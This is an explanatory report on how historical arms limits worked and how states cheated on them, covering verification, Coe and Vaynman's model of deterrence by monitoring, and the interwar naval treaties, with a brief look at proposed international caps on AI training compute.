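# Historical limits on military technology and how states cheated on them

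## What arms limits restrict and how a state can break them

An arms limit is an agreed cap or ban on the number, size, testing or possession of a weapon. In 1817 Britain and the United States, recently at war, agreed that each would keep only one warship on Lake Ontario, of no more than 100 tons and with one cannon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) surveys 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. The agreements that reveal most about cheating date from the century after the First World War, when the great powers tried to restrain battleships, germ weapons, nuclear explosives and long-range missiles, the weapons they most feared in one another's hands. Several of those limits held for decades, but others failed. The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme within about two years of signing a ban on such weapons.

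### What a limit can restrict

The simplest kind of limit sets a maximum number of weapons. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In principle an inspector only has to count them, but a state can still improve each weapon without exceeding the limit.

Limits on size or quality restrict what each weapon may be. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Someone has to measure the weapons to check compliance, and the parties have to agree beforehand on what to measure. A warship weighs thousands of tons more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones, so the negotiators needed a common definition of a ship's weight to apply the 35,000-ton limit.

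A ban on testing slows the development of new weapons, because engineers cannot be sure that an untested weapon works, but it leaves existing arsenals in place. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. A later treaty capped the power of underground tests at 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT.

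Bans on possession forbid a state to have any of a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. A single forbidden item is enough to prove a breach, but such items are hard to identify because vaccine makers and weapons makers use the same microbes and fermenters. Technology with both civilian and military applications is called dual-use. The convention therefore permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, and an inspector who found a culture of anthrax would still have to determine what it was for.

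An arms limit can also restrict a weapon's purpose instead of a measurable feature, which is useful when nobody knows how the technology will develop. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the international ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. They consider it a success so far. An engineer can hardly evade such a rule with a small design change, but an observer cannot measure a weapon's purpose.

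Lamberth and Scharre use "arms control" more broadly than "arms limit", to include treaties that keep a technology from spreading, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and rules about how armies may use a weapon in battle. Battlefield rules raise different problems, because violations usually happen in the open during a war. The relevant cases of cheating mostly involve what a state builds, tests or stores in peacetime, which an opponent may not discover for years.

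### Breach, circumvention and withdrawal

Critics of arms control often count three kinds of conduct as cheating. Only one of them breaks the agreement.

A breach is an act that the agreement forbids, whether or not anyone notices it. The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany an air force, but from 1925 to 1933 German military pilots trained at a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. States usually hide their breaches, but not always. In March 1935, Hitler openly broke the same treaty by announcing that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription.

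A state circumvents a limit when it keeps to the wording but still gains what the limit was meant to prevent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Both then fitted more of their missiles with several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads without breaking the launcher limit.

It is not always clear whether a state has circumvented a limit or breached it. Before the First World War the European powers had outlawed poison gas in projectiles. At Ypres in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre call technically allowable. In the same article they cite the use of gas in that war as an example of states violating binding treaties. Both descriptions can be right, since the armies later fired gas in shells. Germany's view that the Ypres attack was legal is also open to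 dispute, because a separate 1907 convention had banned poison altogether.

Withdrawal means leaving an agreement openly under its own exit rules. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Neither announcement was a breach, but withdrawal may harm an opponent's security just as seriously as a breach would. The harm then depends on breakout, which is the move from compliance to a usable forbidden capability, and on how long it takes. A state that has lawfully finished its designs and prepared its factories before giving notice needs much less time than one that starts from nothing.

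Some conduct doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In February 2023, Russia declared that it was suspending New START, which provided for withdrawal but not suspension. The United States called the move legally invalid.

Proof of a breach gives the injured party grounds for a complaint or countermeasures. Preventing circumvention requires a better-drafted rule, since inspection can't stop it. If a state withdraws, the other parties can only try persuasion and make their own preparations.

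### Four ways of cheating

A state that decides to break a limit has several methods open to it, and the choice depends largely on what the agreement measures.

A government can exceed a numerical limit and understate the true figure. Germany told Britain that its new battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, but by the treaty's definition it displaced more than 41,000. This works as long as the other side has to rely on declared figures, as it does with battleships, which a foreign naval attaché cannot weigh.

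A state can hide forbidden work inside permitted work without falsifying any figures. The Soviet Union ran much of its germ-weapons research through Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian pharmaceutical front. Outsiders could see the buildings, and the staff had plausible jobs, but outsiders had no way to tell which experiments were for weapons.

A state can also exploit uncertainty in measurement. Under the 150-kiloton cap on underground tests, American seismologists had to estimate the power of a Soviet explosion from the shaking it caused thousands of kilometres away, and for years their estimates could be wrong by as much as a factor of two. A state could in theory carry out a 200-kiloton test without its opponent being able to prove it. The same uncertainty can make a compliant state look guilty, since a 140-kiloton test may register as 200. Officials in Washington disagreed through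 most of the 1980s about whether the Soviet Union took advantage of this margin.

Finally, a state can disguise tests of a banned weapon as permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed the parties to test sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. According to the United States, Russia used that exception to fly a new ground-launched missile to a forbidden range, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over a permitted distance. Each flight looked legal on its own. Russia denied that the missile had a forbidden range.

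### How states check on one another

Verification means gathering evidence and then judging from it whether a party is complying. The judging is often harder. Two agencies of one government may study the same seismic record and disagree about whether it shows a breach, and political leaders then have to decide whether to accuse the other party.

One of the two main sources of evidence about compliance is a state's own satellites, seismometers and radio interception, which it uses without the other side's help. Diplomats call these national technical means. Lamberth and Scharre note that the parties to both Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on them. In the 1972 agreements, each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a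 state has, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

A state may need on-site inspection to detect a breach. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a breach could occur, where they can open a container, measure a missile or take a sample. Governments resist inspections because access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that an opponent could exploit. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off.

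Many agreements provide for neither source of evidence. Wan and colleagues sort their 128 agreements into four levels of oversight: an outside body verifies compliance, states report on themselves, states only consult, or there is no oversight. Nearly 40% have no oversight. They also find that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures are rough, since a minor regional declaration counts as much as a major nuclear treaty. The categories are also loose. The article places SALT in the heyday of independent inspection, although no foreign inspector visited a missile site under it.

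The following agreements supply most of the evidence on how states cheated and on who noticed.

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Treaty of Versailles | German army of 100,000; no submarines, tanks or air force | Allied inspectors in Germany until 1927 | Open German repudiation of the military clauses, 1935 |
| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty | Size, guns and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Declared figures | Ended in December 1936 after Japan's notice |
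| 1930 | London Naval Treaty | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Declared figures | Main limits ended in December 1936 |
| 1935 | Anglo-German Naval Agreement | German fleet at 35% of British tonnage | Declared figures | German denunciation, April 1939 |
| 1936 | Second London Naval Treaty | Size and guns of each ship, with no cap on totals | Declared figures | Collapse with the outbreak of war, 1939 |
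| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions anywhere but underground | National technical means | In force |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Possession of germ weapons | No inspections | In force |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | US withdrawal, 2002 |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Number of long-range missile launchers | National technical means | Expired in 1977 |
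| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means; on-site measurement from 1990 | In force since 1990 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Number of long-range missile launchers and bombers | National technical means | Never in force; US observance ended in 1986 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | National technical means; on-site inspection until 2001 | US withdrawal, 2019 |
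| 1991 | START I | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | National technical means and on-site inspection | Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | International sensor network; inspections only once in force | Not in force |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | National technical means and on-site inspection | Expired in February 2026 with no successor |

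### Why the record is now consulted for AI

Some researchers want a new kind of limit, an international ceiling on how capable AI systems may become, to gain time for research on making more powerful systems safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used to train a system, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. As with older limits, a measurable quantity has to stand in for the thing people fear, and forbidden work may look much like permitted work. No binding international ceiling exists, and what governments have agreed so far is much weaker. In September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification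 (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the Paris Call of 9 November, signatories promised common methods of evaluation and shared warnings about incidents, but they set no common risk limits, and the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi have since agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Most recently, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed ten principles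 for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December).

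## Why a state cheats, and how much monitoring would stop it

Rival states build most of their weapons without any agreed limit, although the competition is expensive for all of them. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes peace terms that a winner imposes on a loser.

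Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control agreements are rare because a state that lets an opponent inspect its weapons may also show it where to strike. They find the fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. They use a mathematical model of two states to derive the conditions under which a state no longer gains by cheating.

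### The bargain between two states

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over territory, influence or anything else they could divide. One may arm, and the other may monitor it. In each period the monitoring state either makes an offer or takes costly action against its opponent, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend money on a new weapon. If the attempt fails, it has to pay again for another chance.

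A state that succeeds in building a forbidden weapon reveals it at once, because it wants its opponent to know. Until then, the work stays hidden unless the monitoring state detects it. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors can miss forbidden work but never raise a false alarm. They add that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change their results, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it complied.

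Without an agreement, the arming state builds up its weapons because a stronger state gets better offers. Its opponent either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. Either response wastes resources that an agreement could save. Under an agreement, the arming state holds back, and the monitoring state rewards it with better offers than it would otherwise make. If the monitoring state detects a breach, it withdraws the reward, and both states act as they would have without an agreement. The monitoring state cannot credibly threaten anything worse, because carrying out the threat would leave it worse off too.

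### When cheating stops paying

The simplest agreement has no inspections, and the monitoring state relies on its own spies, satellites and radio interception. Coe and Vaynman show that such an agreement is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is the payoff the arming state can expect once it has the weapon, and V is the payoff it can expect if its opponent punishes it, so W − V is the gain from success. One period's work succeeds with probability λ and costs the state k. The gain arrives a period later, so it is discounted slightly by δ, the weight below 1 that both states give to the next period.

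The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose. S is the joint gain from the agreement, which is what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict. The monitoring state can offer up to S as a reward for compliance, because if it offered more, it would do better without the agreement. The cheating state loses the reward if its work succeeds and becomes public, which has probability λ. It also loses the reward if the work fails and the monitoring state detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ), where τ is the chance of detection.

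To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.1, k 0.05 and S 1. The disputed issues are worth one unit per period, or ten units over the whole future at this discount, so the agreement saves a tenth of their total value. With a prize of 3, the temptation to cheat is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.22. The expected loss from cheating is 0.09 + 0.81τ, which reaches 0.22 when τ is about 0.16, so a detection chance of about 16% per period is enough to deter cheating.

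This figure is low enough that a state that kept cheating under such monitoring would finish its weapon before anyone caught it about four times in ten. Cheating still wouldn't be worthwhile, because the state would be trading a certain reward for an uncertain one.

| Chance that a period of cheating succeeds (λ) | Prize (W − V) | Temptation to cheat | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
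| 0.1 | 3 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.30 | Even 100% is too low |

Every row holds the other terms fixed, which is a simplification, since a more valuable weapon would probably also change the cost of arming and the gain from the agreement. Even so, the speed of arming matters as much as the size of the prize. If the chance of success halves, the detection chance needed to stop cheating for a prize of 8 falls from 72% to 31%.

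When λ is 0.5, even certain detection would not stop the state from cheating, because its expected loss can never exceed 0.9. The state has an even chance of finishing the weapon before its opponent can respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short and arming is slow, so that the monitoring state can react before much has happened, and their proofs require λ and k to be very small. Their more hopeful conclusions about monitoring therefore do not cover a breakout that is faster than the response to it.

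Coe and Vaynman draw several conclusions from the condition. A state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner, because its secret programme is more likely to succeed quickly. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Dual-use technology makes detection less likely, because forbidden work resembles civilian work. They expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar military value, because warships are large and nobody mistakes them for anything civilian.

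### The danger of being inspected

A state whose own intelligence is too weak to monitor an agreement needs the other side's cooperation, through inspections, overflights or declarations. In the model, if this cooperation revealed only forbidden arming, an agreement would always be possible, however large the prize. If monitoring is perfect and one state breaks the agreement, its opponent sees this immediately and responds as fast as it would have without an agreement. Neither state has lost anything by signing, and both have saved the cost of arming until the breach.

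In practice, the transparency-security trade-off limits cooperation. A visit to check that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also reveal how to attack the base, or how strong the state's other forces are. That information would make war or an arms race more attractive to the monitoring state, which cannot commit to ignoring it. The inspected state will therefore refuse any access that would lead its opponent to exploit the information rather than keep the agreement.

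An agreement with inspections must therefore allow enough access to deter cheating, but not reveal so much that the monitoring state would prefer to attack. In the invented example, suppose that inspections reveal too much once the chance of detection exceeds 60%. With a prize of 3, both states can accept any chance of detection between 16% and 60%. With a prize of 8, the monitoring state needs at least 72%, but the inspected state cannot safely allow more than 60%, so no agreement is possible. (The full model also adjusts the punishment, because the monitoring state may strike while the other is still open to inspection.) If both states can arm, a trade-off too severe for either one prevents a deal.

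The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on making that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing on any of its military bases, so inspectors would need access to many of them. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to explain why the nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but no easy access to military bases.

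How much a state loses by admitting inspectors also depends on how open it already is. Where the press is free and private firms own the relevant plants, outsiders already know most of what an inspector would see. A government that hides the condition of its army and economy, and lets the army run the plants, has much more to lose. An independent inspectorate could in principle limit this loss by reporting only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it not to leak information or suppress evidence.

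### The evidence from three arms races

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three settings: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service would have helped the United States overthrow him.

Between the world wars the great powers limited warships, which they could check without inspections, but not armies or air forces. Conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this. Allied officials had inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and both the British and the French governments thought the inspections had worked.

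Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. In the Locarno treaty, Britain had also guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

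The British statements come from internal papers, in which ministers and admirals had little reason to invent a security motive. Public bargaining positions are less reliable. Coe and Vaynman note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

American officials privately recognised the trade-off as early as 1951, when the CIA studied a possible agreement to count and verify the two sides' armed forces. It concluded that more frequent and thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. The agency expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions because Soviet society was so closed.

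Coe and Vaynman then compare failed negotiations with similar ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials themselves worried that inspectors might learn about warhead design. By 1972 satellites could count launchers, and SALT I limited launchers instead of missiles. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made the agreement possible, but they acknowledge that the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, points out that by 1972 the two sides had roughly equal numbers of long-range missile launchers. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of better satellites from the effect of a more even balance.

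Their other comparison concerns the INF Treaty. Talks stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials eventually decided they could not accept either. The two sides signed in 1987, after negotiators narrowed inspectors' access. The change was partly political, because Soviet leaders had come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation, and that the military risk was small. The severity of the trade-off therefore depended on who was judging it.

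The arms races in the three settings Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending. This share is not an estimate of how much arming the trade-off caused.

### Rival explanations

Miller (1984) argued in *Politics over Promise* that domestic politics had held arms control back as much as any other factor. President Kennedy, for example, wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for the partial ban of 1963. He could not win over the heads of the armed services (the Joint Chiefs of Staff) and did not expect the Senate to ratify a full ban without their support.

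Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic factions mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, governments could adopt the level of monitoring that satisfied the most suspicious faction. The test ban fits this quite well. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 Washington was asking for seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow was offering three, and that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The reply is weaker for missiles with several warheads, because some American officials wanted the weapon and more inspections would not have changed their minds. According to Miller, President Nixon did not pursue a ban on these missiles partly because his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, blamed the Soviet side,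 but the chief American negotiator thought his own military had no interest in a ban.

Vaynman has since given domestic politics a different role, arguing that a change of leader or public unrest can make agreements more likely by making foreign governments less sure of their earlier judgments. A government that is 90% certain its opponent would cheat will not sign an agreement. If its estimate moves towards even odds, an agreement with intrusive monitoring becomes worth the risk. This cannot happen in the earlier model, because each state knows exactly how tempted the other is to cheat.

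Another explanation is that American leaders believed in nuclear superiority and did not want to give it up. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and might get it through an agreement. Cameron gives the example of Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, who told the Senate that the partial test ban could increase the American lead because the United States was better at testing underground. But Cameron finds that later administrations kept improving their weapons while they negotiated, partly to reassure allies and domestic critics. The desire for superiority did not prevent agreements, but it helped keep some weapons out of them.

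John Maurer likewise argues, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), that states often use negotiations to gain an advantage, as when Britain and the United States held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength. Coe and Vaynman accept that this affects what states ask for, but they don't accept that it explains why states so rarely agree.

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to upset it. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims alone don't rule out an agreement, because good enough monitoring deters hostile and friendly states alike from cheating.

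That answer depends on the monitoring state punishing every breach it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps complying with agreements that its opponents have broken. If the monitoring state in the invented example punishes only half of the secret work it detects, deterring cheating for a prize of 3 requires a detection chance of 32% instead of 16%, and no level of monitoring deters it for a prize of 8.

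## Warship tonnage limits, 1922 to 1938

The naval treaties between the world wars test Coe and Vaynman's expectation that states can limit warships without inspections, because none of the treaties provided for inspections. In 1922 the five leading naval powers limited the size, guns and combined weight of their battleships, and in 1930 three of them did the same for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Historians know of no battleship that a party to the treaties built in secret, but Japan, Italy and Germany built ships that were heavier than they declared.

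### The arithmetic of the Washington Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan planned larger fleets. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, according to a history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. Three months later the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty.

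The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt mainly with capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. In practice these were battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and capped each power's total capital ship tonnage (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). Dividing that total by 35,000 gives the number of full-sized battleships a power could eventually own.

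| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ships of 35,000 tons | 15 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

These totals applied to replacements, so the fleets would reach them only gradually. In 1922 Britain kept 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan ten. One of the British ships, HMS *Hood*, weighed 41,200 tons, well above the limit for new ships. With a few listed exceptions, the signatories could not start any new capital ships for ten years, and a ship normally had to be 20 years old before its replacement entered service. The treaty's schedule for Japan, which ibiblio reproduces, ran to 1942 and would leave it with nine capital ships.

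Japan's total tonnage limit was 60% of the American one. Its admirals wanted 70%, which they thought they needed to win a battle in their home waters. They accepted less because the United States and Britain agreed in return to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would then have no well-equipped base at the other end. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the treaty's aim as leaving each signatory enough force to defend itself while making strategic victory too uncertain to be worth risking war.

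Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a navy could build as many of them as it liked.

### What counted as a ton

A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so naval architects call its weight its displacement. The negotiators agreed to measure ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition, provisions and drinking water on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. They used the British ton of 2,240 pounds.

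The tonnage limits excluded fuel, which allowed each navy to choose its own range. The alternative was to count a fixed share of the fuel, but Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel had counted, an American cruiser would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it, while an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean would have needed much less fuel.

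The definition was fair, but it made ships harder to check because they carry fuel at sea. The American cruiser *Pensacola*, for example, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons, within the limit of 10,000, but displaced 11,512 tons fully loaded. An observer who correctly estimated the loaded ship's weight but forgot to subtract the fuel would have wrongly accused the United States of cheating.

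### Why the treaty had no inspectors

The negotiators apparently never considered an inspectorate. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study by the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation for the US arms control agency, found no sign of one in the records of any of the naval talks. The parties relied on each other's good faith and on naval attachés, the officers each navy posted to foreign capitals. According to the study, the admiralties seem to have been satisfied with what their attachés and other intelligence sources told them.

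A battleship took years to build on a slipway that was hard to hide, so a navy could not add one to its fleet without others noticing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required each power to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a new capital ship or carrier, and to give the ship's standard displacement, length, width and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The treaty also made scrapping easy to confirm. A navy had to remove or destroy a condemned ship's guns and either its engines or its armour within six months, and then sink the ship, break it up or convert it to a target within another year.

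The fortification rules were much harder to check. Japan governed a large group of formerly German islands in the Pacific and admitted no foreign naval observers and few civilians. In the late 1920s and 1930s, American officers suspected that Japan was fortifying the islands, and some who had once scorned inspections came to want them. Researchers who later examined Japanese records found nothing to support the suspicion.

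### The race moves to cruisers

With battleships limited, navies competed in the classes whose numbers the treaty had not restricted. The limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns soon became standard for large cruisers, since no navy wanted to build a weaker ship than its rivals.

Britain found large cruisers expensive. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes how, at a conference in Geneva in 1927, the British asked for 70 cruisers to protect their trade and proposed that most of them be smaller ships of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Seventy ships of even this smaller type would have totalled 525,000 tons, as much as Britain's whole allowance of capital ships. The United States wanted large cruisers and a total of about 250,000 tons, and the conference failed.

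Navies also improved the battleships they already had. The Washington Treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but it barred most navies from changing a ship's main guns or side armour. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* recounts how Japan began with its four oldest capital ships, which became slower as they gained armour. In 1930 the powers informally agreed to allow more extensive work, and Japan then put huge resources into rebuilding its battle fleet.

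By 1930 the Depression had made governments eager to save money, and a conference in London reached the agreement that the Geneva conference had not. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and removed nine older ships from the battle fleets, leaving Britain and the United States with 15 each and Japan with nine. It also divided cruisers into two classes by their guns and set totals for all the smaller warships of the three largest navies. France and Italy did not accept these totals.

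| Tons allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

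Japan came within a fraction of a per cent of the 70% of American tonnage it wanted overall, but fell further short in heavy cruisers, which both navies thought decisive. An American senator and a Japanese ambassador had negotiated the compromise. The United States also agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan's tonnage in that class would be about 72% of the American total in 1935 and the ratio would decline only afterwards.

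The additional categories gave states more limits to exploit. The treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan built torpedo boats just inside that limit with the guns and torpedoes of a small destroyer. If their declared weights were accurate, these boats circumvented the treaty without violating it. Similarly, when Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, it gave the *Mogami* and its three sister ships fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and counted them as light cruisers. Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers* records that the naval staff had the ships designed so that 8-inch turrets could quickly replace the original ones. Japan made the change on all four ships in 1939 and 1940, when the treaty no longer applied. This gave it four heavy cruisers beyond the twelve the treaty had allowed, in much less time than building new ones would have taken.

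### Japan's withdrawal and the treaties that followed

The compromise of 1930 was very unpopular in the Japanese navy. Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval staff, had demanded a 70% ratio in heavy cruisers, and Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's support to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won approval for the treaty, an assassin shot him, and he later died of the wound. Kato's allies gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. By then many Japanese saw the ratio as a Western statement of their inferiority, according to the study by the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, while American officers had come to treat it as the natural measure of naval strength.

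Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and under the exit clause this ended the treaty for all five powers on 31 December 1936. The main limits of the 1930 treaty expired the same day. At a second London conference, Japan asked for the same upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

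In June 1935, Britain separately agreed that Germany could build a fleet up to 35% of the size of Britain's. This set aside the much lower naval limits of the Treaty of Versailles. Germany also accepted the other powers' limits on individual ships. The British Admiralty hoped to learn what Germany was building and to prevent a race to build more ships. The agreement barely constrained Hitler, because German shipyards would need years to reach 35%. Germany had started work on the battleship *Gneisenau* before signing.

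In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty without limits on total tonnage. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives its terms. The treaty kept the limit on battleships at 35,000 tons and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused to accept the lower one by April 1937. The parties would build no more heavy cruisers before 1943, and new light cruisers could not exceed 8,000 tons.

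The treaty relied on advance notice instead of limits on total tonnage. Each government had to send the others its building programme early in the year, and then each ship's weight, dimensions, engine power, speed and guns at least four months before starting construction. If the design changed significantly before work began, the government had to wait another four months. This gave the others time to respond with their own designs, provided the figures were true.

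Japan did not sign the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, and it accepted no new naval limits after its earlier ones lapsed at the end of that year. In November 1937 it began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. *Yamato* was the most extreme warship of the period, but it breached no treaty because Japan was no longer bound by one. Its designers had started work in 1934, while the earlier treaties were still in force. This was also legal, since those treaties restricted building and acquiring ships but not designing them.

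### How far the ships exceeded their declared weight

The breaches were smaller and less conspicuous. All the weights below are standard displacements, so differences in fuel do not affect the comparison.

| Ship | Limit for one ship | Declared | Actual | Excess over declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola*, United States | 10,000 | 9,100 | 9,100 | None |
| *Gorizia*, Italy | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
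| *Mogami* class, Japan | 10,000 | 8,500 | 11,200 (redesign of 1936) | 32% |
| *Bismarck*, Germany | 35,000 | 35,000 | More than 41,000 | At least 17% |

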